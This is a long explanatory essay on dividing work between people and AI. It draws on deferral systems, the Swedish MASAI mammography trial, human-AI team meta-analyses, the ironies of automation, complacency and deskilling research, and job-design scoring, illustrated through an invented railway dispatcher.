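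The largest test used old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in England, where two readers look at each mammogram and a further opinion can settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this procedure, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the procedure alone and detected as many cancers. Clinicians would have needed to do 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also deferred to clinicians on a larger share of images from women over 70, for whom the AI did worse than the human reader.

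In a second test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferral still improved three of them, but not the two strongest. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers gave the program an unfair advantage by training it on the same cases they used to test it. Even then, it barely improved on the two AI systems alone.

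A railway could run the same check on its past disruptions before paying for a deferral system. If a rule chosen using the correct answers can't beat the AI, no rule based on the same score and chosen without them will. The researchers conclude that the two systems and the radiologists did not complement each other. But the result shows only that the confidence score could not identify the cases in which a radiologist would have done better, and some other signal might still identify them.

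Later systems give the clinician more than the case itself. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Strong and colleagues in which a language model passes on uncertain cases along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. This may save the clinician time, but it loses one advantage of CoDoC, where the clinician's judgement stays independent of the AI's.

### Sorting by risk: the Swedish mammography trial

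CoDoC's designers tested it only on historical data. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) divided cases in a working screening programme, where it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other group, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it.

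Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the exact division for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Examinations | Who read them | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One radiologist | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One radiologist, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two radiologists, with the AI's marks | 208 |
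| No score | 306 | Standard procedure | 0 |

Radiologists looked at the images in every case and made every decision to recall a woman for further tests, so the AI decided no case alone. They saw the AI's score for each examination, but first looked at the images without its marks. The AI flagged the examinations with roughly the highest 1% of scores, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the suspicion was obviously false. They recalled fewer than half of them (189 of 490), and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

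Across all the women, results were better in the AI group than in the control group, which had standard reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). Radiologists did 61,248 readings for the AI group and 109,692 for the control group, a reduction of 44%, and the rate of false positives was about the same in both groups.

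Detecting more cancers would be less impressive if the AI group also had more cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final analysis, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group would not have over 20% more interval cancers, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

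This is strong evidence that a hospital can use an AI's score to allocate human attention without harming patients in the ways the trial measured. It is less clear whether the sorting or the marks led to the detection of the extra cancers, because the AI group had both. The trial took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

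The deferral formula might have led to a different division. If the AI had cleared cases with scores of 1 to 7 alone, radiologists would have done about 30,000 fewer readings, out of 46,345 in the first part of the trial, and screening would have missed up to six more cancers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and on what else the radiologists could do with the time saved. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist in every decision, partly because the legal and ethical position of an AI that reads alone was uncertain.

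### Do people and AI do better together?

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show that the combination beat the AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared the combination with both humans alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

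In the meta-analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. These figures are values of Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Afroogh and colleagues report that combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 in decision tasks but tended to gain when the task was to create something. It mattered more whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The AI is better in the invented railway, where it gets 908 cases right and the dispatcher gets 890.

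*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis by the same team, found a loss of 0.35 across 171 results, compared with 0.23 before. The margins of error overlap, so the loss may not have grown. Combinations still did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results. The update's finding of a continued loss matters because the original meta-analysis had found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes. That result might have suggested that the losses were disappearing.

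These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because results varied widely between experiments. In most of the experiments, the AI gave advice on every case and a person made the final decision. This arrangement differs from deferral and is close to Allocation A, in which the dispatcher approves or rejects the AI's plan, so the findings are a warning about Allocation A more than about dividing the cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the meta-analysis that where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has usually made decisions worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

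### Why teams fall short

In the invented railway example, much depends on complementarity, that is, on the dispatcher and the AI making their mistakes on different cases. If their mistakes were unrelated within each kind of disruption, at least one of them would be right in about 988 of the 1,000 cases. If their mistakes overlapped as much as the figures allow, at least one would be right in only 938, and even a supervisor who always knew whom to believe could do no better than the simple split into routine and unusual disruptions.

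People and software make some of the same errors when they depend on the same information. If both plan around the maintenance centre's estimate of two hours and the repair takes four, both plans fail. Software trained on dispatchers' past decisions may also learn their mistakes. A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different evidence, which is a reason to let the dispatcher keep phoning the crew leader even if the software makes good estimates.

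But complementary errors are useful only if someone can tell which answer to trust. A dispatcher who settled each disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would get about 899 cases right, which is better than the dispatcher alone but worse than the AI alone, the same pattern as in the meta-analysis. To beat the AI, the dispatcher has to override it mainly when it is wrong.

People often fail to divide decisions according to who is more accurate. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half worked with an aid that was more accurate than they were, and half with one that was less accurate. The students relied too little on the better aid and too much on the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether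 they had been right improved their use of the better aid but did not stop them from following the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw themselves as part of a team and thought they should use both members' judgments, even when one was clearly less accurate. The students were not trained operators, but the same idea could easily occur to a dispatcher whose employer describes the software as a colleague.

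Doctors have made both kinds of mistake. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians had access to better answers than their own and made little use of them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians who started with the correct diagnosis switched to a wrong one that the AI suggested.

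People may be able to learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 publications behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn, for example from being told how their decisions turned out. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when people learned the outcomes. When the AI also explained its advice, the combinations on average beat the better of the human or the AI alone, but they tended to do worse than that when people got explanations without outcomes. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the results. Still, telling dispatchers how each plan worked out takes little effort, and without that information they have no good way of knowing when to trust the software.

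Deferral avoids much of this difficulty because a rule determines whether to rely on the person or the AI before the person sees the case. The rule can also be wrong, as it was for the misdirected disruptions, but a railway can measure the rule's mistakes and adjust it.

### Fixed skill and unchanged effort

The formula treats the dispatcher's error rates as fixed. But the railway measured the 85% figure for unusual disruptions while dispatchers were handling all 1,000 cases, and they may get worse at these disruptions if the AI takes most of the routine cases and they get less practice. MASAI could not have detected such a change by comparing its two groups, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

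The formula also assumes that people try equally hard however the cases reach them. But when a system defers a case, the dispatcher learns something about it. A dispatcher who knows that a disruption was difficult for the AI may study it more carefully. One who sees the AI's score on every case may stop looking closely at those with reassuring scores.

Lång and colleagues planned to take advantage of an effect of this kind. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. The false positive rate did not rise, so the scores do not seem to have made radiologists recall more healthy women. But the researchers warn that people may come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000, so it would be understandable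 if their attention slipped.

A trial in a working clinic at least includes such effects for as long as it lasts. The English test of CoDoC could not, because it used decisions clinicians had made years earlier, when they were reading every woman's mammogram. Under CoDoC, they would read only the images the AI could not settle. They might read these better, with more time for each, or worse, with fewer clear examples for comparison.

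## Checking whether a person can do the job that remains

Designers can assign each function to whichever performs it better, the human or the AI, and still create a job nobody can do, because the dispatcher has to perform all the remaining functions together, often within a few minutes.

An allocation is workable only if the person can do each function on its own and the whole set together under realistic conditions, including the busiest ones. The set includes the work that the allocation itself creates, such as giving the machine information, waiting for it, interpreting its output and noticing when it is wrong.

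### What Allocation A leaves the dispatcher

The table lists what the dispatcher has to do under Allocation A, where the AI makes the plans. The details are invented.

| Function | Origin | What the dispatcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the plan | Kept from the old job | A picture of where the trains are and where they could go |
| Explain the plan to drivers and stations | Kept from the old job | The reasons for the plan |
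| Tell the software that the crew's saw has broken | Created by the allocation | Knowledge of what the software already assumes |
| Notice when the software goes wrong | Created by the allocation | An idea of what a good plan would look like |
| Take over when it fails | Left over | Every skill of the old job, at short notice |

An experienced dispatcher could do any one of these, but perhaps not all of them on the evening of the fallen tree. Suppose the AI's plan appears at 17:11. The dispatcher spends two minutes reading it, one ringing the crew leader, one entering the news about the saw and one answering a station with a full platform. It is now 17:16, and the decision must be made within a minute. Building another plan takes four minutes, so the dispatcher can reject the AI's plan but has no time to replace it.

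A survey of average workload would miss this problem, because the software makes the job easier on most days. It reduces work in quiet hours but adds some during a disruption, so designers have to measure those peaks separately. They also have to count the work of monitoring the software, which a dispatcher who is responsible for the outcome has to do whether or not anyone listed it as a function.

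### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why leftover allocation tends to produce such jobs. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators control temperatures, flows and pressures. In her account, the designer considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. Most of it is supervisory control, which means watching the automatic system and stepping in when needed.

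Stepping in takes skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Someone who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. The dispatcher has seven minutes to decide after the tree falls. Operators generally take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they then need more skill than normal.

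Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for rare events, and writes that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can signal these events, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

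The last step in Bainbridge's argument is about checking decisions, and it applies most directly to AI. She writes that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". For example, a railway buys rescheduling software because it can consider more trains and constraints than a dispatcher can, so the dispatcher can't follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the plan, it is unclear why the railway should trust it to overrule the plan.

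### The ironies of AI

Forty years later, the engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, found in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that these problems had persisted and that AI added new ones. She restated her "automation conundrum": the more functions designers automate, and the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

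Several of her five ironies concern how hard it is to understand a system that learns. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, so operators have to guess them from experience, and those guesses may become wrong when the system learns something new. Its developers may not know which situations were missing from its training data, and the operator is even less likely to know. A system that writes fluent prose is harder still to understand because it leaves out cues that people use to judge information, such as its source and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

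Another irony is that people fail to notice when they have lost track. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to their actual awareness. So a railway can't find out whether its dispatchers are following the traffic just by asking them. Recommendations can also mislead people who are paying attention, because people tend to start from the AI's answer and then look for reasons to agree or disagree with it. Allocation A imposes this order.

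The most dated of Endsley's ironies is that AI is "still not that intelligent", which she illustrated with an early version of ChatGPT. Her other points don't depend on it, as long as the AI sometimes makes mistakes. Zinsli and colleagues argue that supervision gets harder as AI improves, because the fabrications of a good language model are sophisticated and hard to detect, while anyone can spot those of a poor one.

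Endsley also cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had trouble understanding or working with the automation. These accidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but the count does not measure how often supervision fails, because it leaves out flights on which the pilots caught the fault in time.

### How people monitor in experiments

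The classic experiment on complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that seems to be working, used a flight simulator on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high, constantly low, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

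That second result may not contradict the half-hour limit on vigilance, because the sessions lasted only half an hour. An experiment also has to include enough failures to measure, whereas a dispatcher might wait weeks for a seriously bad plan. The two findings describe different dangers, and Allocation A exposes the dispatcher to both. On a quiet night the dispatcher's attention may lapse because nothing happens, and in a disruption phone calls may draw it away from the software. A review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention.

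The amount of automation matters too. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, performance tended to improve while the automation worked (average rank correlation +0.51) and to worsen when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). These correlations run from +1 (performance always improves with more automation) to −1 (it always gets worse).

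This trade-off was steeper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlations were +0.68 during normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The automation chooses the action under Allocation A and mostly does not under Allocation B, so the result is a weak reason to prefer Allocation B if the railway expects dispatchers to take over. It is weak because the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The results of one of the experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, were also mixed. People recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task, but they were more aware of the situation when it made the selection. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour in real control rooms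 also apply to these figures.

### Skills that go unused

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack these skills. Recent evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the search.

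*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to Sánchez, the study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

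The drop is large, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Examinations weren't randomly assigned, and the patients examined without AI may have been different once AI was available for others. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. The drop was bigger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection when doctors work without it.

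A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
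|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly differently after AI than before it, which is evidence against both lasting learning and deskilling. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, though. Given the margin of error, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp could still have been up to about a quarter lower after AI. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest growths, where AI seems to help most, according to *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*. Doctors who had come to rely on AI to find tiny adenomas could have lost that skill without affecting the trial's results. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is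 not between rival research groups.

Even a real loss would not by itself be a reason to do without AI. In the same analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it. Suppose a hospital gained these 2.2 points whenever AI was on and lost the full 6 points found in the Polish study whenever it was off. The losses would outweigh the gains only if AI was off in more than about a quarter of examinations. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different countries. It would be less reassuring in a control room, where the software may fail during the same disruptions that make mistakes most harmful.

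Beginners need separate consideration because they may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. In a retrospective study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. Colonoscopy also favours learning, because the trainee still does the whole examination while the AI points out what to look at. By contrast, a trainee dispatcher under Allocation A sees finished plans and never has to build one.

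### Is supervising AI beyond human capabilities?

Zinsli and colleagues go further than Endsley. They write that supervising an AI "exceeds human capabilities" when the AI processes far more data than people can and uses a model they don't understand. They conclude that people are not suited to supervising AI, or to evaluating its recommendations and bearing responsibility for them. In a later paper from the same project, *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that the task "normally" exceeds human capabilities. Neither paper tests the claim. It rests on Bainbridge's and Endsley's arguments and on the point that explanations don't help much if the person's role stays passive.

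The strong version is right if supervising means retracing the AI's reasoning and catching every error, because no dispatcher can do that for fourteen trains in six minutes. But a supervisor can often reject a plan without understanding the software. If the plan assumes that the track will reopen at 19:00 and the crew leader has just said that the saw is broken, the dispatcher knows enough to reject it. The radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial could likewise look at the images themselves, and they recalled fewer than half of the women whom the AI had flagged most strongly.

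Dispatchers supervising the railway's AI also only need to correct more plans than they spoil. In the invented test of 1,000 disruptions, the AI alone got 908 right. Suppose dispatchers replace 30 of its 92 bad plans with good ones and 15 of its good plans with bad ones. The total rises to 923. If their attention slips and they correct only nine bad plans while still spoiling 15 good ones, the total falls to 902, which is worse than the AI alone. The railway can therefore measure whether people can supervise this AI, although the answer may change as dispatchers get used to the software.

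According to Bainbridge, a person can take over when the process is slow enough for them to spend several minutes working out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When failures develop at speeds between these, operators can gain time to think by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. Frequent alarms also help, because they give operators regular experience of controlling the process. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

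The invented railway meets some of these conditions. Dispatchers can hold trains while they think, though this causes delays, and the signalling prevents collisions in the meantime. Grid engineers cannot pause the grid in this way once lines begin to disconnect. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show how badly a takeover can go without preparation. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* recounts that investigators blamed a new system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and that the pilots had not had enough training in switching it off when it activated by mistake.

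So Dettling and colleagues' softer wording is easier to defend, and it still counts against Allocation A. The railway could improve the odds by having dispatchers plan by hand briefly each shift, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. This would keep the skill in use and show whether it was fading. But the dispatcher would still have at most one minute to replace a bad plan at 17:16.

### Ability is not meaningfulness

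None of these objections depends on whether dispatchers find their work worthwhile. A railway that cared only about punctual trains would have the same reasons to doubt Allocation A. Dispatchers who loved approving plans would still run out of time on the evening of the fallen tree, and could still forget how to build a plan. Evidence that people supervise machines badly therefore supports a stricter kind of ability-based allocation, not the meaning-based criterion. Under this stricter kind, designers check the whole job and keep checking it as people's skills change.

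Being able to do the work and finding it meaningful are easy to confuse because the same researchers argue for both. Zinsli and colleagues want a "psychologically meaningful role", but their criteria for knowledge and learning protect a person's ability to do the work, and they treat motivation separately. Endsley recommends dividing functions so that people keep "meaningful roles" because they will stay engaged and keep their expertise, so she could have written "active" without weakening her argument.

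Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, and described a job without skill as "very boring but very responsible". She also cites a preliminary 1979 study in which operators reported a greater feeling of achievement where the process was easy to control, the interface was good and their activities were varied. These were correlations, and a feeling of achievement doesn't show that the operators made fewer mistakes.

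A railway could meet the objections about ability and still leave its dispatchers with meaningless work. Suppose it puts a second dispatcher on every busy shift, pays for weekly simulator sessions, and finds in tests that its dispatchers catch most bad plans and can take over in time. They might still spend nearly every evening approving plans that needed no approval, and see no point in it. Only the meaning-based criterion would give the railway a reason to change that job.

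## Rating how meaningful the human role is

To apply the meaning-based criterion, the railway has to judge how meaningful a role would be, preferably before it buys the software. Work psychologists have developed several rating methods that can help. The best known comes from the Job Characteristics Model.

### Five features of a job

In *Motivation through the Design of Work*, Hackman and Oldham (1976) try to explain why some jobs motivate people without outside rewards. They argue that people feel good when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. This requires three states of mind: experienced meaningfulness, a feeling of responsibility for the outcome, and knowledge of the results. They trace each state to features of the job that a designer can change.

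| Feature | Meaning | State it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The work takes many different activities and skills | Meaningfulness |
| Task identity | The person completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome | Meaningfulness |
| Task significance | The work has a substantial effect on other people | Meaningfulness |
| Autonomy | The person decides when and how to do the work | Responsibility |
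| Feedback | Doing the work shows the person how well they are doing it | Knowledge of results |

The three features that contribute to meaningfulness can partly make up for each other. Someone who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes is more likely to find the work meaningful than someone who fills boxes with paper clips, even if both jobs take about the same skill. Solving a puzzle doesn't affect anyone else, but people can still become absorbed in it because it stretches their abilities.

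### Scoring two allocations

Hackman and Oldham combine the features, each rated from 1 to 7, into a motivating potential score:

*(skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback*

The formula averages the first three features because any of them can make work meaningful. It multiplies the result by autonomy and feedback because, according to the model, people also need to feel responsible and to know how well they did.

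The railway example uses the formula to compare Allocation A, where the AI makes the plans, with Allocation B, where the dispatcher makes them. The railway and all the ratings are invented.

| Feature | A | B | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 3 | 5 | Under B, the dispatcher also builds plans |
| Task identity | 2 | 6 | Under A, the dispatcher joins when the plan is finished |
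| Task significance | 7 | 7 | None: thousands of passengers depend on the result |
| Autonomy | 2 | 5 | Under A, the dispatcher can only approve or reject |
| Feedback | 3 | 5 | Under B, the dispatcher sees how their own plan works out |
| **Score** | **24** | **150** | |

For Allocation A, the first three ratings average 4, so the score is 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. For Allocation B, they average 6, so the score is 6 × 5 × 5 = 150. Possible scores range from 1 to 343. *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974), the questionnaire that supplies the ratings, reports an average score of about 125. One engineering maintenance job scored 260, while a job processing cheques in the back room of a bank scored 30.

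The bank job had fairly high significance, since the clerks handled large amounts of other people's money. But they had little say in how they worked and seldom learned whether they were doing it well. The dispatcher under Allocation A is in much the same position. If nobody depended on the trains and significance fell from 7 to 1, Allocation A's score would drop only from 24 to 12, and Allocation B would still score 100. So the importance of the control room can't make up for a poor role in it. Significance doesn't help in choosing between the allocations either, because the passengers are the same under both.

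### Multiplying or adding

Multiplying the ratings makes the gap between the two allocations look very large, but there is little evidence that this is the right way to combine them. Hackman and Oldham compared their formula with four alternatives, one of which added the five ratings, using data from 658 employees in 62 jobs. The sum predicted how motivated and satisfied people were slightly better than the formula did. Its correlation was 0.51 with motivation, against 0.46 for the formula, and 0.52 with general satisfaction, against 0.49. The researchers considered these differences too small to matter in practice.

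Adding the ratings gives Allocation A 17 points out of 35 and Allocation B 28, so B still ranks higher. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose the railway rates a version of Allocation C in which the dispatcher has great freedom to direct the AI functions but rarely learns the results (7, 6, 7; autonomy 7; feedback 2). The sum is 29, one point above Allocation B, but the multiplied score is only about 93, which is below B's. In such a case, the railway would do better to look at the feedback rating than to argue about the formula. If it can show dispatchers how their decisions turned out, this version of Allocation C beats Allocation B by either method.

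### How much of the score is about meaningfulness

The score measures a job's potential to motivate, which is broader than meaningfulness. In the model, only the average of the first three ratings contributes to meaningfulness, and that average is 4 under Allocation A and 6 under Allocation B. Most of the gap between the scores of 24 and 150 comes from autonomy and feedback.

Later data complicate this division. Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet (2000), in *The Importance of the Critical Psychological States in the Job Characteristics Model*, pooled thirteen studies that had measured the whole model. Experienced meaningfulness correlated with skill variety at 0.46, significance at 0.45, autonomy at 0.42, feedback at 0.38 and task identity at 0.24. Autonomy correlated more strongly with meaningfulness than task identity did, although the model links autonomy to responsibility instead. For the dispatcher,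 most of the difference between the allocations in the first three ratings comes from task identity. Without it, the averages would be 5 and 6. Allocation B is probably the more meaningful role, but more because of its autonomy than the formula suggests.

These correlations have weaknesses. A single study supplied 6,405 of the 8,964 participants. People also described their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, and someone who likes a job may describe everything about it favourably.

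Behson and colleagues also give a reason to measure meaningfulness directly. A manager can add variety to a job and produce only "more boring, meaningless things to do". If the railway also asked dispatchers under Allocation A to file reports and record platform announcements, their rating for skill variety might rise while the job got worse. On the 1974 questionnaire, people mark how far they agree with four statements about meaningfulness, including "Most people on this job find the work very meaningful". But according to Paul Spector's *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, most users of the questionnaire have included only the 15 items on the five features. A railway that did the same would leave out the four statements closest to what the meaning-based criterion requires.

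Even a direct measure of meaningfulness wouldn't show that the dispatchers work well. Among the 658 employees, experienced meaningfulness correlated with motivation at 0.64 but with managers' ratings of their work at only 0.13. Managers' ratings are a crude measure, and the correlation with motivation is higher partly because the same questionnaire measured both. Still, a high meaningfulness rating is weak evidence that a dispatcher will make fewer mistakes.

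People also differ in what they want from work. Skill variety correlated with meaningfulness at 0.57 among the quarter of employees with the strongest desire for personal growth, and at 0.23 among the quarter with the weakest. Both correlations were positive, so the researchers found no sign that richer jobs harm the second group. But a railway whose dispatchers took the job for its regular hours may gain less from Allocation B than the scores suggest.

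### Anchors for work with AI

On a scale from 1 to 7 with no descriptions, raters must decide for themselves what a 3 means. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) therefore provides anchors, which are short descriptions of a low, medium and high rating for people who work with AI. Its ten criteria include the five features of the Job Characteristics Model. Most of the other five come from a 2006 extension of that model and concern the thinking a job requires, such as problem solving. Zinsli and colleagues added anchors for knowledge and learning. The table paraphrases the anchors for five of the ten criteria and for knowledge and learning.

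| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task significance | People don't see what they or the AI contribute | They see it in part | They see both contributions and the effect on others |
| Task identity | People perform isolated actions | People do some steps and the AI does key ones | People plan, prepare, carry out and follow up |
| Autonomy in decisions | The AI decides or enforces set options | People choose among a few AI options | People can use their own ideas and fully override the AI |
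| Problem solving | The AI gives fixed solutions | The AI proposes solutions that people can adapt | People develop solutions and the AI provides none |
| Information processing | People receive finished results | People interpret what the AI has selected | People search and analyse, using data the AI has only structured |
| Knowledge | People rarely use what they know | They use it now and then | They use it continuously |
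| Learning | People gain little experience | They get ideas from experience but rarely test them | They reflect on experience and test improvements |

Allocation A rates low on task identity, problem solving and information processing. Allocation B rates high on task identity and problem solving, but medium on information processing because the AI selects the evidence the dispatcher sees.

Using the anchors also corrects the 7 that Allocation A received for significance. That rating was about the railway's effect on passengers, whereas the anchor is about whether dispatchers can see their own contribution. If they approve forty plans in a row and none needed their approval, they might honestly answer "low". Changing the 7 to a 2 would lower Allocation A's score from 24 to 14.

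Some anchors, however, reflect a particular view of good design. A role can rate high on problem solving only if the AI provides no solutions, so a role supported by a system that recommends plans cannot rate high, even if users find the work absorbing. The anchors help describe how Allocations A and B differ, but a better rating for B is not independent evidence that dispatchers would prefer it. Hamouche and colleagues also give no rule for combining the ten ratings, so a railway still has to decide whether more problem solving is worth slower feedback.

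### The heating firm

Zinsli and colleagues use their fictitious heating and ventilation company to show how ratings can change a design. Its engineers spend a lot of time preparing quotations. They could learn from earlier ones, but there are too many to read. The company wants AI to help.

The project team looks at two subtasks, analysing the project data and planning the system. For each, it lists AI functions that would support the engineer as well as ones that would replace them, so that it considers more than automation. In the first design, the AI collects the data, finds patterns and risks, and writes the system requirements. The engineer instructs the AI and checks the requirements. For planning, the engineer develops several options and states hypotheses about them, for example that one will perform better. The AI lists pros and cons, and the engineer chooses an option and checks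 that it is feasible. This use of AI to test a person's hypotheses is called evaluative AI.

The team then rates how meaningful the engineer's new role is. Planning gets a good rating because engineers keep using their knowledge and can learn from the AI's evidence. Data analysis gets a poor one because engineers who no longer study the buildings may lose the understanding they need to check the AI's requirements. They would also stop learning things they need for planning. In the final design, the engineers analyse the data themselves and use AI only to test their options.

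The team leaves the interface until last because a clearer display of the AI's requirements would not have given the engineers the knowledge to judge them. Two subtasks in this example also depend on each other, since automating the analysis would have made the planning worse.

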